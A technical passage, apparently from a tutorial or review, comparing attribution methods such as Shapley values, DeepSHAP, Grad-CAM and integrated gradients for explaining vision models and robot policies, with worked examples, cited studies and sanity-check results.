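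All these estimates are random, so two runs can rank regions differently. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's results with exact values for small logical functions, and the rankings almost never matched. With the baseline held fixed, Chen and colleagues' estimates did approach the exact values as the number of samples grew, so some of the mismatch may come from different definitions of v(S). Running the estimate twice with different random seeds is an easy way to check whether the number of samples is sufficient.

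### DeepSHAP and expected gradients

With access to the network's internals, far fewer evaluations are necessary, but the result may no longer be a Shapley value.

**DeepSHAP** builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced. DeepLIFT records each neuron's activation on the image and on the baseline, then passes the difference in the output backward through the layers. At a nonlinear step, its Rescale rule uses the average slope between baseline and image. In the grasp example, the sum of the evidence rises from 0 to 1.5 while the score rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 2/3. The handle receives 2/3 and the shadow 1/3. DeepSHAP averages such results over several baselines. Lundberg and Lee describe it as an approximation of Shapley values that treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear. Chen and colleagues classify DeepSHAP as biased but free of random variation,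 so repeating the calculation with the same baselines does not reveal its error.

**Expected gradients** are the variant of integrated gradients that avoids the choice of a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define them as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where x′ is a random image from the dataset and α a random number between 0 and 1. Erion and colleagues use 100 samples for their maps. If the only baseline is "neither handle nor shadow", the result is the same as for integrated gradients, 2/3 and 1/3. The SHAP software offers a method of this type as GradientExplainer, so a map labelled "SHAP" may contain something other than Shapley values of regions.

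Erion and colleagues also used expected gradients during training, to penalize large differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. On small photographs, this made a classifier more robust to noise but reduced its accuracy from 93% to 85%. Training can also become slow. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that, for a ResNet-50 with 32 baselines per image, expected gradients took about 130 times as much computing time as the paper's own method, X-Gradient.

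### Dividing the image in stages

Another way to save evaluations is to start with a few large regions and divide only those that matter. Teneggi and colleagues' method, h-Shap, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants.
2. Evaluate all 16 coalitions of the quadrants and compute their exact Shapley values.
3. Discard quadrants whose value is at or below a threshold, for example zero.
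4. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, until the regions reach a minimum size.

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels and a minimum size of 16 by 16, each relevant region takes at most 64 evaluations. Every region that remains at the end gets the same score, so the final map does not rank them.

Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap gives the exact Shapley values if the classifier responds whenever at least one region contains the target object. They tested it on synthetic images with crosses, blood smears with malaria parasites, and street scenes with green traffic lights. Its maps matched the known object locations better than those of other Shapley-based methods, and it was 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster than h-Shap, but its maps matched the locations less well. Overlap with an object does not prove that a map is faithful to the classifier, but it is a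 reasonable test for the synthetic images, where the classifier was over 99% accurate and only the crosses determined the label.

A robot's speed or turning rate rarely meets this condition. A person on one side of a quadrant may slow the robot down while an open doorway on the other side speeds it up. If the two effects cancel, h-Shap discards the quadrant and misses both.

The malaria images also showed that regions can be too small. When the minimum size was reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, the map failed because a patch that small does not contain enough of a cell for the model to recognize it. Regions in a robot's camera image should likewise be large enough to show a recognizable part, such as a handle.

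PartitionExplainer, part of the SHAP software, also uses a hierarchy but is based on Owen values, which average only over orders in which the members of a group stay together. This restriction greatly reduces the number of coalitions.

### Shap-CAM

Shapley values can also explain a layer's feature maps instead of the image. Two methods with almost the same name do this in different ways.

He, Nabil and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, treat each channel as a player in SHAP-CAM, a method made for a drone that steers by depth images. SHAP-CAM adds up weighted feature maps as Grad-CAM does, but its weights come from DeepSHAP values instead of averaged gradients. Both methods use one weight per channel for the whole image, so both can highlight a pattern in places where it had no effect.

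*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each position in the last convolutional layer as a player. When a position is absent, the method replaces its activations with the average of the whole feature map. Each position's Shapley value becomes its score in the heatmap, without channel weights. VGG16 has a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so the default of 10,000 sampled orders requires nearly two million evaluations. The layers up to the grid run once, and each evaluation runs only the layers after it.

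Zheng and colleagues multiplied 2,000 ImageNet photographs by each method's maps and measured how far the class probability fell. The average drop was 28.0% for Shap-CAM, 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Shap-CAM was barely better than Grad-CAM at locating objects, with 40.5% of the map's total inside the object's box compared with 40.0%.

### Shapley values for agents that act over time

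A robot's action affects what it sees next, so v(S) could measure either the action or its consequences. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three targets for agents trained by trial and error. Behaviour is the probability of the chosen action. Outcome is the total reward the agent can expect if it lacks some features in the current state but acts normally afterwards. Prediction is an estimate of that reward. If the shadow changed the direction of a grasp but not whether it succeeded, it would have a high score for behaviour and a score near zero for outcome.

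Their method, FastSVERL, replaces repeated sampling with training. One network learns to predict v(S) for any state and coalition, and a second learns to predict the Shapley values directly. An explanation takes a single forward pass, after which the method spreads any gap between the sum of the values and the required total evenly over the features. Beechey and Şimşek also found that they could replace the first network with single random samples of v(S), which halved the training time.

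Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training still converged in versions with up to 36 features, but exact values were infeasible to compute for comparison. They did not test images or continuous actions. They expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but consider continuous states harder because stored experience covers them only sparsely. A camera-based policy has both continuous states and continuous actions. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which a later section describes, applies Shapley values to whole runs of a VLA policy.

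### How regions and baselines change the scores

Suppose the engineer divides the handle into an upper and a lower half, each with evidence of 0.5. The shadow also has 0.5 and the score is still capped at 1, so the three regions are interchangeable and each receives 1/3. The handle's total falls from 0.75 to 0.67 and the shadow's value rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although the image and the model are the same. Dividing the shadow instead would leave the totals at 0.75 and 0.25.

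Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for duplicated features, using a version of v(S) in which seeing one copy reveals the other. If the shadow appears as two features in this way, for instance because two cameras show it, its total again rises from 0.25 to 0.33. They consider it a serious weakness that the scores depend on which features someone counts separately.

Owen values partly solve this problem. If the two halves of the handle form a group, the handle receives 0.75 in total and the shadow 0.25, as before. However, someone still has to choose the groups, so it is best to define the regions before seeing any scores and to check whether the conclusion holds under a different division.

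The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline already contains the shadow, the handle receives 0.5 and the shadow 0, as with integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues point out that a mean-image baseline gives too little credit to regions that resemble it. For example, a table that looks the same in every training image would get almost no credit, even if the policy depended on it.

SHAP scores are easier to interpret when the baseline matches a concrete question. He et al. use a depth image without obstacles, so their scores explain why the drone flies differently than it would in open space. An average over many images is harder to interpret. For example, if a robot turns left at half of all junctions and right at the rest, its average turning rate is zero, and the scores explain why it turns instead of driving straight into the wall between the two branches.

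### Images the model has never seen

A camera frame with grey squares over half the table is unlike anything in the training data, so the policy's response to it may have little to do with how the policy uses the table in normal operation. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw of methods that replace features independently of one another. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

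Shapley values can be misleading when a policy reacts to the masking itself. If a policy stops whenever part of its view is blocked, the target score may be 1 for the complete image and 0 for every incomplete one. Each of the n regions then receives a value of 1/n, and this uniform map does not show what the policy uses in an ordinary scene.

There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- Replace regions with content from real images, or use a real photograph of the empty scene as the baseline.
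- Fill the gaps with a generative model that takes the visible regions into account.
- Train a surrogate, a second model that learns to predict the original model's output from partly masked images.
- Train the original model on masked images from the start.

Chen and colleagues consider generative models and surrogates the most promising for existing models, but note that the quality of their approximations is hard to measure. A generative model may also put back the mug the engineer wanted to remove, and a surrogate is a different network from the one on the robot. With any method, looking at a few dozen altered images and the resulting actions will often reveal a problem like the stopping policy.

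### Marginal, conditional and causal versions

Filling gaps according to what is visible changes more than the realism of the images, because it changes the definition of v(S). The main versions are:

- **Baseline:** fill the missing regions from one fixed image.
- **Marginal:** fill them from random images in the dataset, ignoring the visible regions, and average the scores. This equals the average of the baseline version over those images.
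- **Conditional:** fill them with content that is likely given the visible regions, and average the scores.
- **Causal:** fill them with what would follow if someone had set the visible regions to their current state, according to an assumed order of cause and effect.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. KernelSHAP, however, assumes independent features and so estimates the marginal one.

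Suppose half the images in a dataset show a mug together with its shadow, and the other half show neither. One policy gives a score of 1 if it sees the mug and 0 otherwise. Another responds in the same way to the shadow and ignores the mug. On an image with both, each policy scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The three versions divide that 0.5 as follows:

| Version | Policy that uses only the mug | Policy that uses only the shadow |
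|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Mug 0.5, shadow 0 | Mug 0, shadow 0.5 |
| Conditional | Mug 0.25, shadow 0.25 | Mug 0.25, shadow 0.25 |
| Causal | Mug 0.5, shadow 0 | Mug 0.25, shadow 0.25 |

The conditional version cannot distinguish the two policies, because the shadow implies that the mug is there and so gets credit even from the policy that ignores it. The causal version gives the mug credit for causing the shadow, which partly hides the second policy's fault. Only the marginal version fully separates the policies, because it tests them on images of a mug without a shadow and a shadow without a mug. The policies behave identically on every image in the dataset, so no method limited to realistic images could tell them apart.

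Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal versions a catch-22, because the conditional version requires a model of how all the features are related and the marginal version requires unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues reply that correlated features cause the same problem for many other explanation methods, and even the coefficients of a linear regression. They recommend the marginal version to learn how a model computes its output, and the conditional version to learn which information its output reflects. An engineer who suspects that a policy uses the shadow should therefore choose the marginal version, or a baseline without the shadow.

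### A robot arm and a lever

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared two of these versions on a real robot. The robot's policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, moves a lever from one angle to another. It receives eight state variables rather than pixels: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. It outputs movements for three joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

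The inputs depend strongly on one another. The joint angles determine the gripper's position and therefore its distance from the lever. Moving the arm while it holds the lever changes the lever's angle. For causal SHAP, Remman and colleagues specified a causal order: the desired angle, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

They explained three moments from 15 test runs, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which determine the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up over half of the total KernelSHAP magnitude for the shoulder, elbow and gripper. Causal SHAP moved some of this credit to the joint angles.

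Remman and colleagues conclude that including causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition, but one of their results is a counterexample. At the moment of grasping, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest overall score of the eight inputs, although the arm can hardly grasp a lever without knowing where it is. They suspect that the method gave the credit to variables earlier in the causal order. The software also forced them to include causal links that they knew or suspected to be wrong, such as an effect of the joint angles on the gripper opening.

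The study had no independent measure of which explanation was right, and the two versions measure different things. KernelSHAP estimates how much the network uses an input directly, which an engineer needs to know if the distance sensor fails. Causal SHAP is better suited to estimating how the arm's posture affected the action, whether directly or through other inputs. Image regions also depend on one another, since one half of a mug can largely be predicted from the other, but specifying a causal order for them is usually much harder.

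### Can Shapley values rank features wrongly?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They found logical functions for which irrelevant features receive higher Shapley values than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of variables.

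One of Huang and Marques-Silva's small functions can be written as a rule for a robot. If the mug is visible, the robot grasps only if the handle is free. Otherwise, it grasps only if the grey cup is visible. In the current frame, the mug and the cup are visible but the handle is blocked, so the robot does not grasp. The cup is irrelevant here, because the robot would not grasp even if the cup were absent. But if all combinations of inputs are equally likely, as Huang and Marques-Silva assume, the cup still has a Shapley value of +0.125, compared with −0.25 for the mug and −0.375 for the handle.

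The cup's score comes from coalitions in which the mug's state is unknown, including some cases where the mug is absent and the cup decides the action. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some coalitions should not count in an explanation. A defender of Shapley values could reply that the cup does affect this policy in general, and that the score correctly shows that the cup's presence favours grasping. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should cover only the current scene or also nearby alternatives.

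The grasp score poses the same problem. The handle alone guarantees a score of 1, so the shadow is irrelevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. Yet the shadow's Shapley value is 0.25, because it would have raised the score if the handle had been missing. An engineer looking for hidden weaknesses may well want to see that 0.25, but would be wrong to conclude that the shadow affected this grasp.

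Kumar and colleagues object to a different kind of ranking, in which inputs of different sizes receive equal credit. If a score is the product of several independent inputs that each average zero, all of them receive the same Shapley value, whatever their sizes. Equal credit is defensible here because setting any input to zero makes the whole score zero. Kumar and colleagues also show that a high Shapley value does not indicate which change would raise the score further. For f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², an input of 1 has a Shapley value of 2 relative to the average score over a standard normal distribution, yet both raising and lowering x reduce the score.

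These examples prove that rankings can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens in vision models, whose inputs are far from uniformly distributed logical variables. Checking a single region takes one extra evaluation, to compute v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the score on the full image minus the score with only that region missing. This difference is 0 for the shadow and 0.5 for the handle. Permutation sampling already computes it whenever a region comes last in an order, so the software could report it next to the Shapley value with almost no extra computation.

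## The three methods compared on the same model

Take the grasp score f(a, b) = min(1, a + b) again, with a handle of strength 1, a shadow of strength 0.5 and a baseline with neither. The methods produce these scores for the same function and the same image:

| Method | Handle | Shadow | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0 | How fast would the score change if this input became slightly stronger? |
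| Grad-CAM, treating the two strengths as one feature map with two cells | 0 | 0 | Where does the layer contain a pattern that, on average, would raise the score if it became slightly stronger? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | How much does this input add as both inputs grow together from the baseline? |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much does this input add on average, over both orders of adding them? |
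| Removing one region at a time | 0.5 | 0 | How much would the score fall if only this input were missing? |

All five rows are correct. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM are blank because the score has saturated. The other three methods compare the image with versions that lack some of the evidence, but they remove the evidence differently. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to 1, while the single removals add up to 0.5.

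Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices built into attribution methods: what counts as an absent feature, the reference input, the path from the reference to the image, the set of altered images, and the quantity a method passes back through the layers. In their view, asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

With weaker evidence, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the score stays below its ceiling, and the last four rows all become (0.4, 0.2). Only gradient saliency differs, with (1, 1), because it measures rates of change instead of contributions. So if methods with the same target score and baseline agree on one camera frame but disagree on the next, the score may have saturated in the second frame, or that frame's regions may have begun to substitute for one another.

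### Access, cost and choices

| | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Shapley values of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Gradients at the input | Gradients at the input | Activations and gradients of one layer | Outputs only |
| Passes per image | 1 forward, 1 backward | Usually 20 to 300 of each | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | About 1,900 forward for 20 regions and 100 orders |
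| Resolution | Pixel | Pixel | Cell or patch token, often 7 × 7 to 16 × 16 | Regions the user defines |
| Signed scores | Yes, but many displays drop the sign | Yes | Not after the usual ReLU | Yes |
| Scores add up to the output | No | Yes, to the difference from the baseline | Not in general | Yes, to the difference from the baseline |
| Main choices besides the target score | Colour reduction, display range | Baseline, path, number of steps | Layer, tensor, source of the gradients, ReLU | Regions, baseline, number of samples |
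| Use while the robot is moving | Possible for small models | Usually too slow | Possible for small models | Offline only |

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers with roughly 9 to 88 million parameters. On one graphics card, Grad-CAM took an average of 27 milliseconds per map, gradient saliency took 32 and integrated gradients took 480. Occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records how much the score drops, took 11 seconds.

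The shorter times are only a rough guide. SmoothGrad averaged 21 milliseconds, less than a single saliency map, even though it needs more passes, so fixed overheads probably made up much of the measured time. A policy that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per query, which would be enough to include a 30-millisecond map, but a VLA model with several billion parameters may take most of that time to produce the action.

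### Skeletons and tactile images

*Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Applied Intelligence*, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP, on networks that recognize human activity. The networks take a moving skeleton as input instead of images. The skeleton is a set of body key points with positions, velocities, accelerations and the bones between them, so Grad-CAM scores key points instead of image cells.

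One network classified everyday actions, and the other looked for signs of cerebral palsy in 557 recordings of infants. Tempel and colleagues ranked the key points with each method, then altered the network's connections for up to ten top-ranked points. With either method's ranking, performance fell more than it did with randomly chosen points, except when Grad-CAM was applied to one layer, discussed below. For all three everyday actions tested, accuracy fell further with Grad-CAM's ranking. With SHAP's ranking, accuracy fell at least as much at first, but it stopped falling after about six key points for "pick up" and four for "put on a shoe".

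Tempel and colleagues acknowledge that this test may favour Grad-CAM because it changes connections inside the network, whereas SHAP scores the inputs. The two methods also ordered the key points differently, and the study had no independent record of which points the networks used.

The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of method. Grad-CAM scores from two late layers of the same network had a rank correlation of only 0.24 on the everyday actions and −0.13 on the infant recordings. In the infant network, one of these layers picks out important moments and activates all key points at once. Its ranking gave erratic results when the researchers altered the connections.

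For one class of everyday actions, Grad-CAM took 0.06 hours and SHAP took 3.22 hours. On the infant recordings, they took 0.35 and 3.25 hours. The SHAP times cover one batch of 20 reference examples, and the study used five batches, so a full run would take about 16 hours. SHAP scores position, velocity, bones and acceleration separately, which Grad-CAM cannot do in a late layer that has already merged them. Tempel and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for quick spatial feedback and SHAP for detailed offline analysis. Their measurements are much stronger evidence for the difference in speed than for any ranking by faithfulness.

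*Explainable Neural Networks for Incipient Slip Sensing in Robot Tactile Learning* (Polak, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses images from a camera inside a soft robot fingertip. The camera films markers that shift as an object begins to slip. From each image, a small convolutional network predicts how far the grip is from slipping, on a scale from 0% (full slip) to 100% (firmly held). Polak trained one network on raw images and another on the difference between images taken before and after contact. The thesis compares Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Poly-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM with finer maps, but not SHAP.

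Polak greyed out the highest-ranked pixels step by step in 42 images and measured how much the prediction changed. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means the prediction changed more.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Poly-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference images | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Raw images | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM on one network and worse on the other, even though both have the same architecture and task. The standard deviations are between 0.10 and 0.20, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

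Grad-CAM's scores also look better than they should. When Polak removed everything that Grad-CAM had highlighted strongly, the prediction hardly changed. It changed later, when the procedure ran out of highlighted pixels and began to erase the centre of the contact area, so Grad-CAM's scores improved because of pixels it had not highlighted. The early part of the test separates the methods better. After about 10% of the pixels were removed from the difference images, the score was 0.7 for Grad-CAM, 0.5 for integrated gradients and 0.3 for Poly-CAM. By the thesis's formula, these scores correspond to shifts in the prediction of roughly 16, 29 and 45 percentage points.

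### Rankings change with the architecture

Nishankar and colleagues also tested whether a method that does well on one network does well on others. They used 1,000 photographs and eight classifiers, and explained the class each classifier predicted. None of the classifiers is a robot model, but they include a standard vision transformer of the kind many policies use to process images. The table gives the share of photographs in which the map's brightest pixel lay inside a box around the object. Choosing a pixel at random would score about 0.61.

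| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

GradientSHAP is a version of expected gradients. Grad-CAM falls from first place to below chance on EfficientViT-B2, which replaces the usual softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. Across all pairs of classifiers, the rank correlation between their orderings of the methods averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical orderings.

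The test is also lenient, because the boxes are large and usually central. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the map's total that lay within the object's exact outline, no method they tested exceeded 0.60 on any classifier. On Swin-B, another transformer, Grad-CAM dropped from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51.

The maps' stability under slight changes to the image also depended on the architecture. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps changed much less than those of integrated gradients (0.27 against 0.89, where lower is more stable), but on ViT-B/16 they changed more (1.94 against 1.11).

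Neither overlap with the object nor stability shows that an explanation is faithful. The benchmark's two faithfulness measures compare attribution scores with the change in output after altering pixels. On the first, average correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). On the second, the differences narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues used only 20 random alterations per image for the first measure, so a more thorough test might find differences. The benchmark offers no good basis for calling one of these methods the most faithful.

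### Comparisons on robot policies

Two studies from 2026 compare attribution methods on VLA models in simulation. Both use camera images, but neither compares all three methods.

*IMPACT-VLA* scores whole inputs instead of image regions. The inputs are a wrist camera, an external camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. The method divides each task into three to six phases and treats each input in each phase as a player, for example the wrist camera during the second phase. A coalition's value is the robot's success when it runs the whole task with only that coalition's players intact, so the test is closed-loop. The study applies the method to OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

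The researchers then replaced the one to five highest-ranked players and measured how much success fell, or kept only those players and measured how much success returned. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Ranking based on | Success lost without the top players | Success regained with only the top players |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one player at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
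| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Shapley values clearly outperformed the immediate change in the action in both tests. An input can evidently alter the next movement greatly without deciding whether the task succeeds, or the reverse. A single-frame attribution map cannot capture this difference.

The advantage over single removals is clear only in the right-hand column. Redundancy may explain it, because single removals can miss inputs that substitute for each other. If the handle and the shadow in the grasp score both had strength 1, removing either one would leave the score at 1. Single removals would then give (0, 0), while Shapley values would give (0.5, 0.5).

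Removing each player once takes far fewer runs than computing Shapley values, though. A task with five phases has 20 players, and with the study's 128 sampled orders, Shapley values require 2,688 runs of the task for each baseline. Single removals require 21 runs, not counting repeats to average out chance. The ranking was fairly robust to the choice of baseline, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 across mean images, grey, blur and noise.

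Agrawal and colleagues score image patches on the VLA model Evo-1. They compare GRAF-VLA, their gradient-weighted attention method, with plain attention from action tokens to image patches and with random regions. On the Meta-World benchmark, GRAF-VLA was the most faithful both when they masked the top-ranked patches and when they kept only those, until the effect levelled off at the largest fraction of patches. On LIBERO, it was far better than random regions but beat plain attention only when more than half the patches remained.

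### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. To most of them, conflict meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one thought the raw values of different methods could not be compared directly.

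One of the study's measures of these conflicts is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. On photographs classified by a ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored the same ready-made object regions, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, was 0.001.

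Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely a method divides the image. That is plausible, but LIME and KernelSHAP may also agree because they are closely related. A fairer test would add up the pixel scores within the same regions before comparing all four methods.

Their results on a table of criminal defendants' records, with seven features per person, point to another cause of disagreement. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second estimates contributions relative to a baseline. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because people compare methods that measure different quantities.

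In a second study, 25 participants from universities and companies judged pairs of conflicting explanations for the same kind of records. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

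Choosing between maps by intuition is particularly risky when looking for faults. A map that highlights the mug looks more sensible than one that highlights the shadow, but the model may be wrongly relying on the shadow.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control how much explanations disagree while training a model. This could reduce confusion, but agreement does not show that an explanation is right. For example, gradient saliency and Grad-CAM agree perfectly on the grasp score, but both miss the handle.

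### Choosing a method for a question

None of these studies runs gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Shapley values of image regions on the same robot policy, so the choice between them has to be based mostly on what each method calculates and how much computation it needs.

Gradient saliency suits questions about small disturbances, such as sensor noise or a slight change in brightness. Grad-CAM is a reasonable start for a quick look at many frames, or for a live display on a small model, if the engineer chooses the layer in advance and checks the neighbouring layers. Nishankar and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid Grad-CAM on encoders with linear attention, and Polak's results are a reason to avoid it for details as small as a single marker.

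Shapley values over a few regions are best for measuring how much the handle, the shadow and the table each contributed compared with an empty scene, especially if the model could use one region in place of another. When gradients are available, integrated gradients summed over the same regions are an alternative that takes less compute. The two methods can differ, as they do for the grasp score, so it is worth computing both on a few frames before relying on integrated gradients alone.

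To check whether the arm would still have reached for the grey cup without the shadow, the engineer can replace the shadow with plain table and query the policy once more. Checking whether the whole task would still have succeeded takes repeated closed-loop runs, because the immediate change in the action predicted success less well in the *IMPACT-VLA* experiments.

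## Testing whether a map depends on what the model learned

A heat map that traces the outline of a mug does not by itself show that the policy used the mug. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, would trace the same outline without any access to the policy. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps for an image classifier with edge-detector output and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it.

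Even a convolutional network that has learned nothing can produce outlines. Take a row of eight pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

x = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)

An untrained filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. A ReLU removes negative results, and the score is the sum of the rest. Only the two pixels next to the step give a positive result, so the score is (x₅ − x₃) + (x₆ − x₄), and its gradient is

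(0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

The map highlights the step and is blank elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues derive the two-dimensional version for a network with one 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive, and that pattern is constant across a uniform wall and changes at an edge.

### The two randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed checking whether a map changes when the network no longer contains what it learned. Their first test randomizes the weights:

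1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and leave all the others trained.

The second test randomizes the training labels:

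1. Shuffle the labels among the training images.
2. Train the same architecture on them until it fits more than 95% of the training set. It can do this only by memorizing, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.
3. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Rank correlation compares the order of the scores in two maps. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed order. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches. A third measure, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), compares the outlines in the maps.

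The weight test used an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet, whose weights were randomized in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however much of the network was random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply gradients by image content.

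In the label test, which trains a network on random labels, the gradient saliency and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that these images make the test hard to interpret. A digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and both may be right.

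Researchers built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a network with random weights. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks and both objects in the random ones, so it passed the test.

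Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples, but these are enough to disprove the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the weights. This does not make the method a good choice, because Nie and colleagues found that it gives almost the same picture for every class of a trained network.

For a robot, this test is best run on cluttered scenes, because an unchanged map proves little when the scene is a single mug on an empty table.

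### The choice of measure

Adebayo and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they measured the similarity between maps. Grad-CAM passed overall, but by SSIM its maps for Inception changed about as little as those of guided backpropagation.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a similar conflict for integrated gradients on an Inception network. Omitting multiplication by the image roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. Rank correlation was near zero from the first randomized layer onward, with or without the multiplication.

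Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify a more basic problem with SSIM. For two matching patches A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and the second factor is small. A method that returned pure noise would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Raw gradients resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

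Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. The SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in scores between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains some, but far from all, of the difference between methods.

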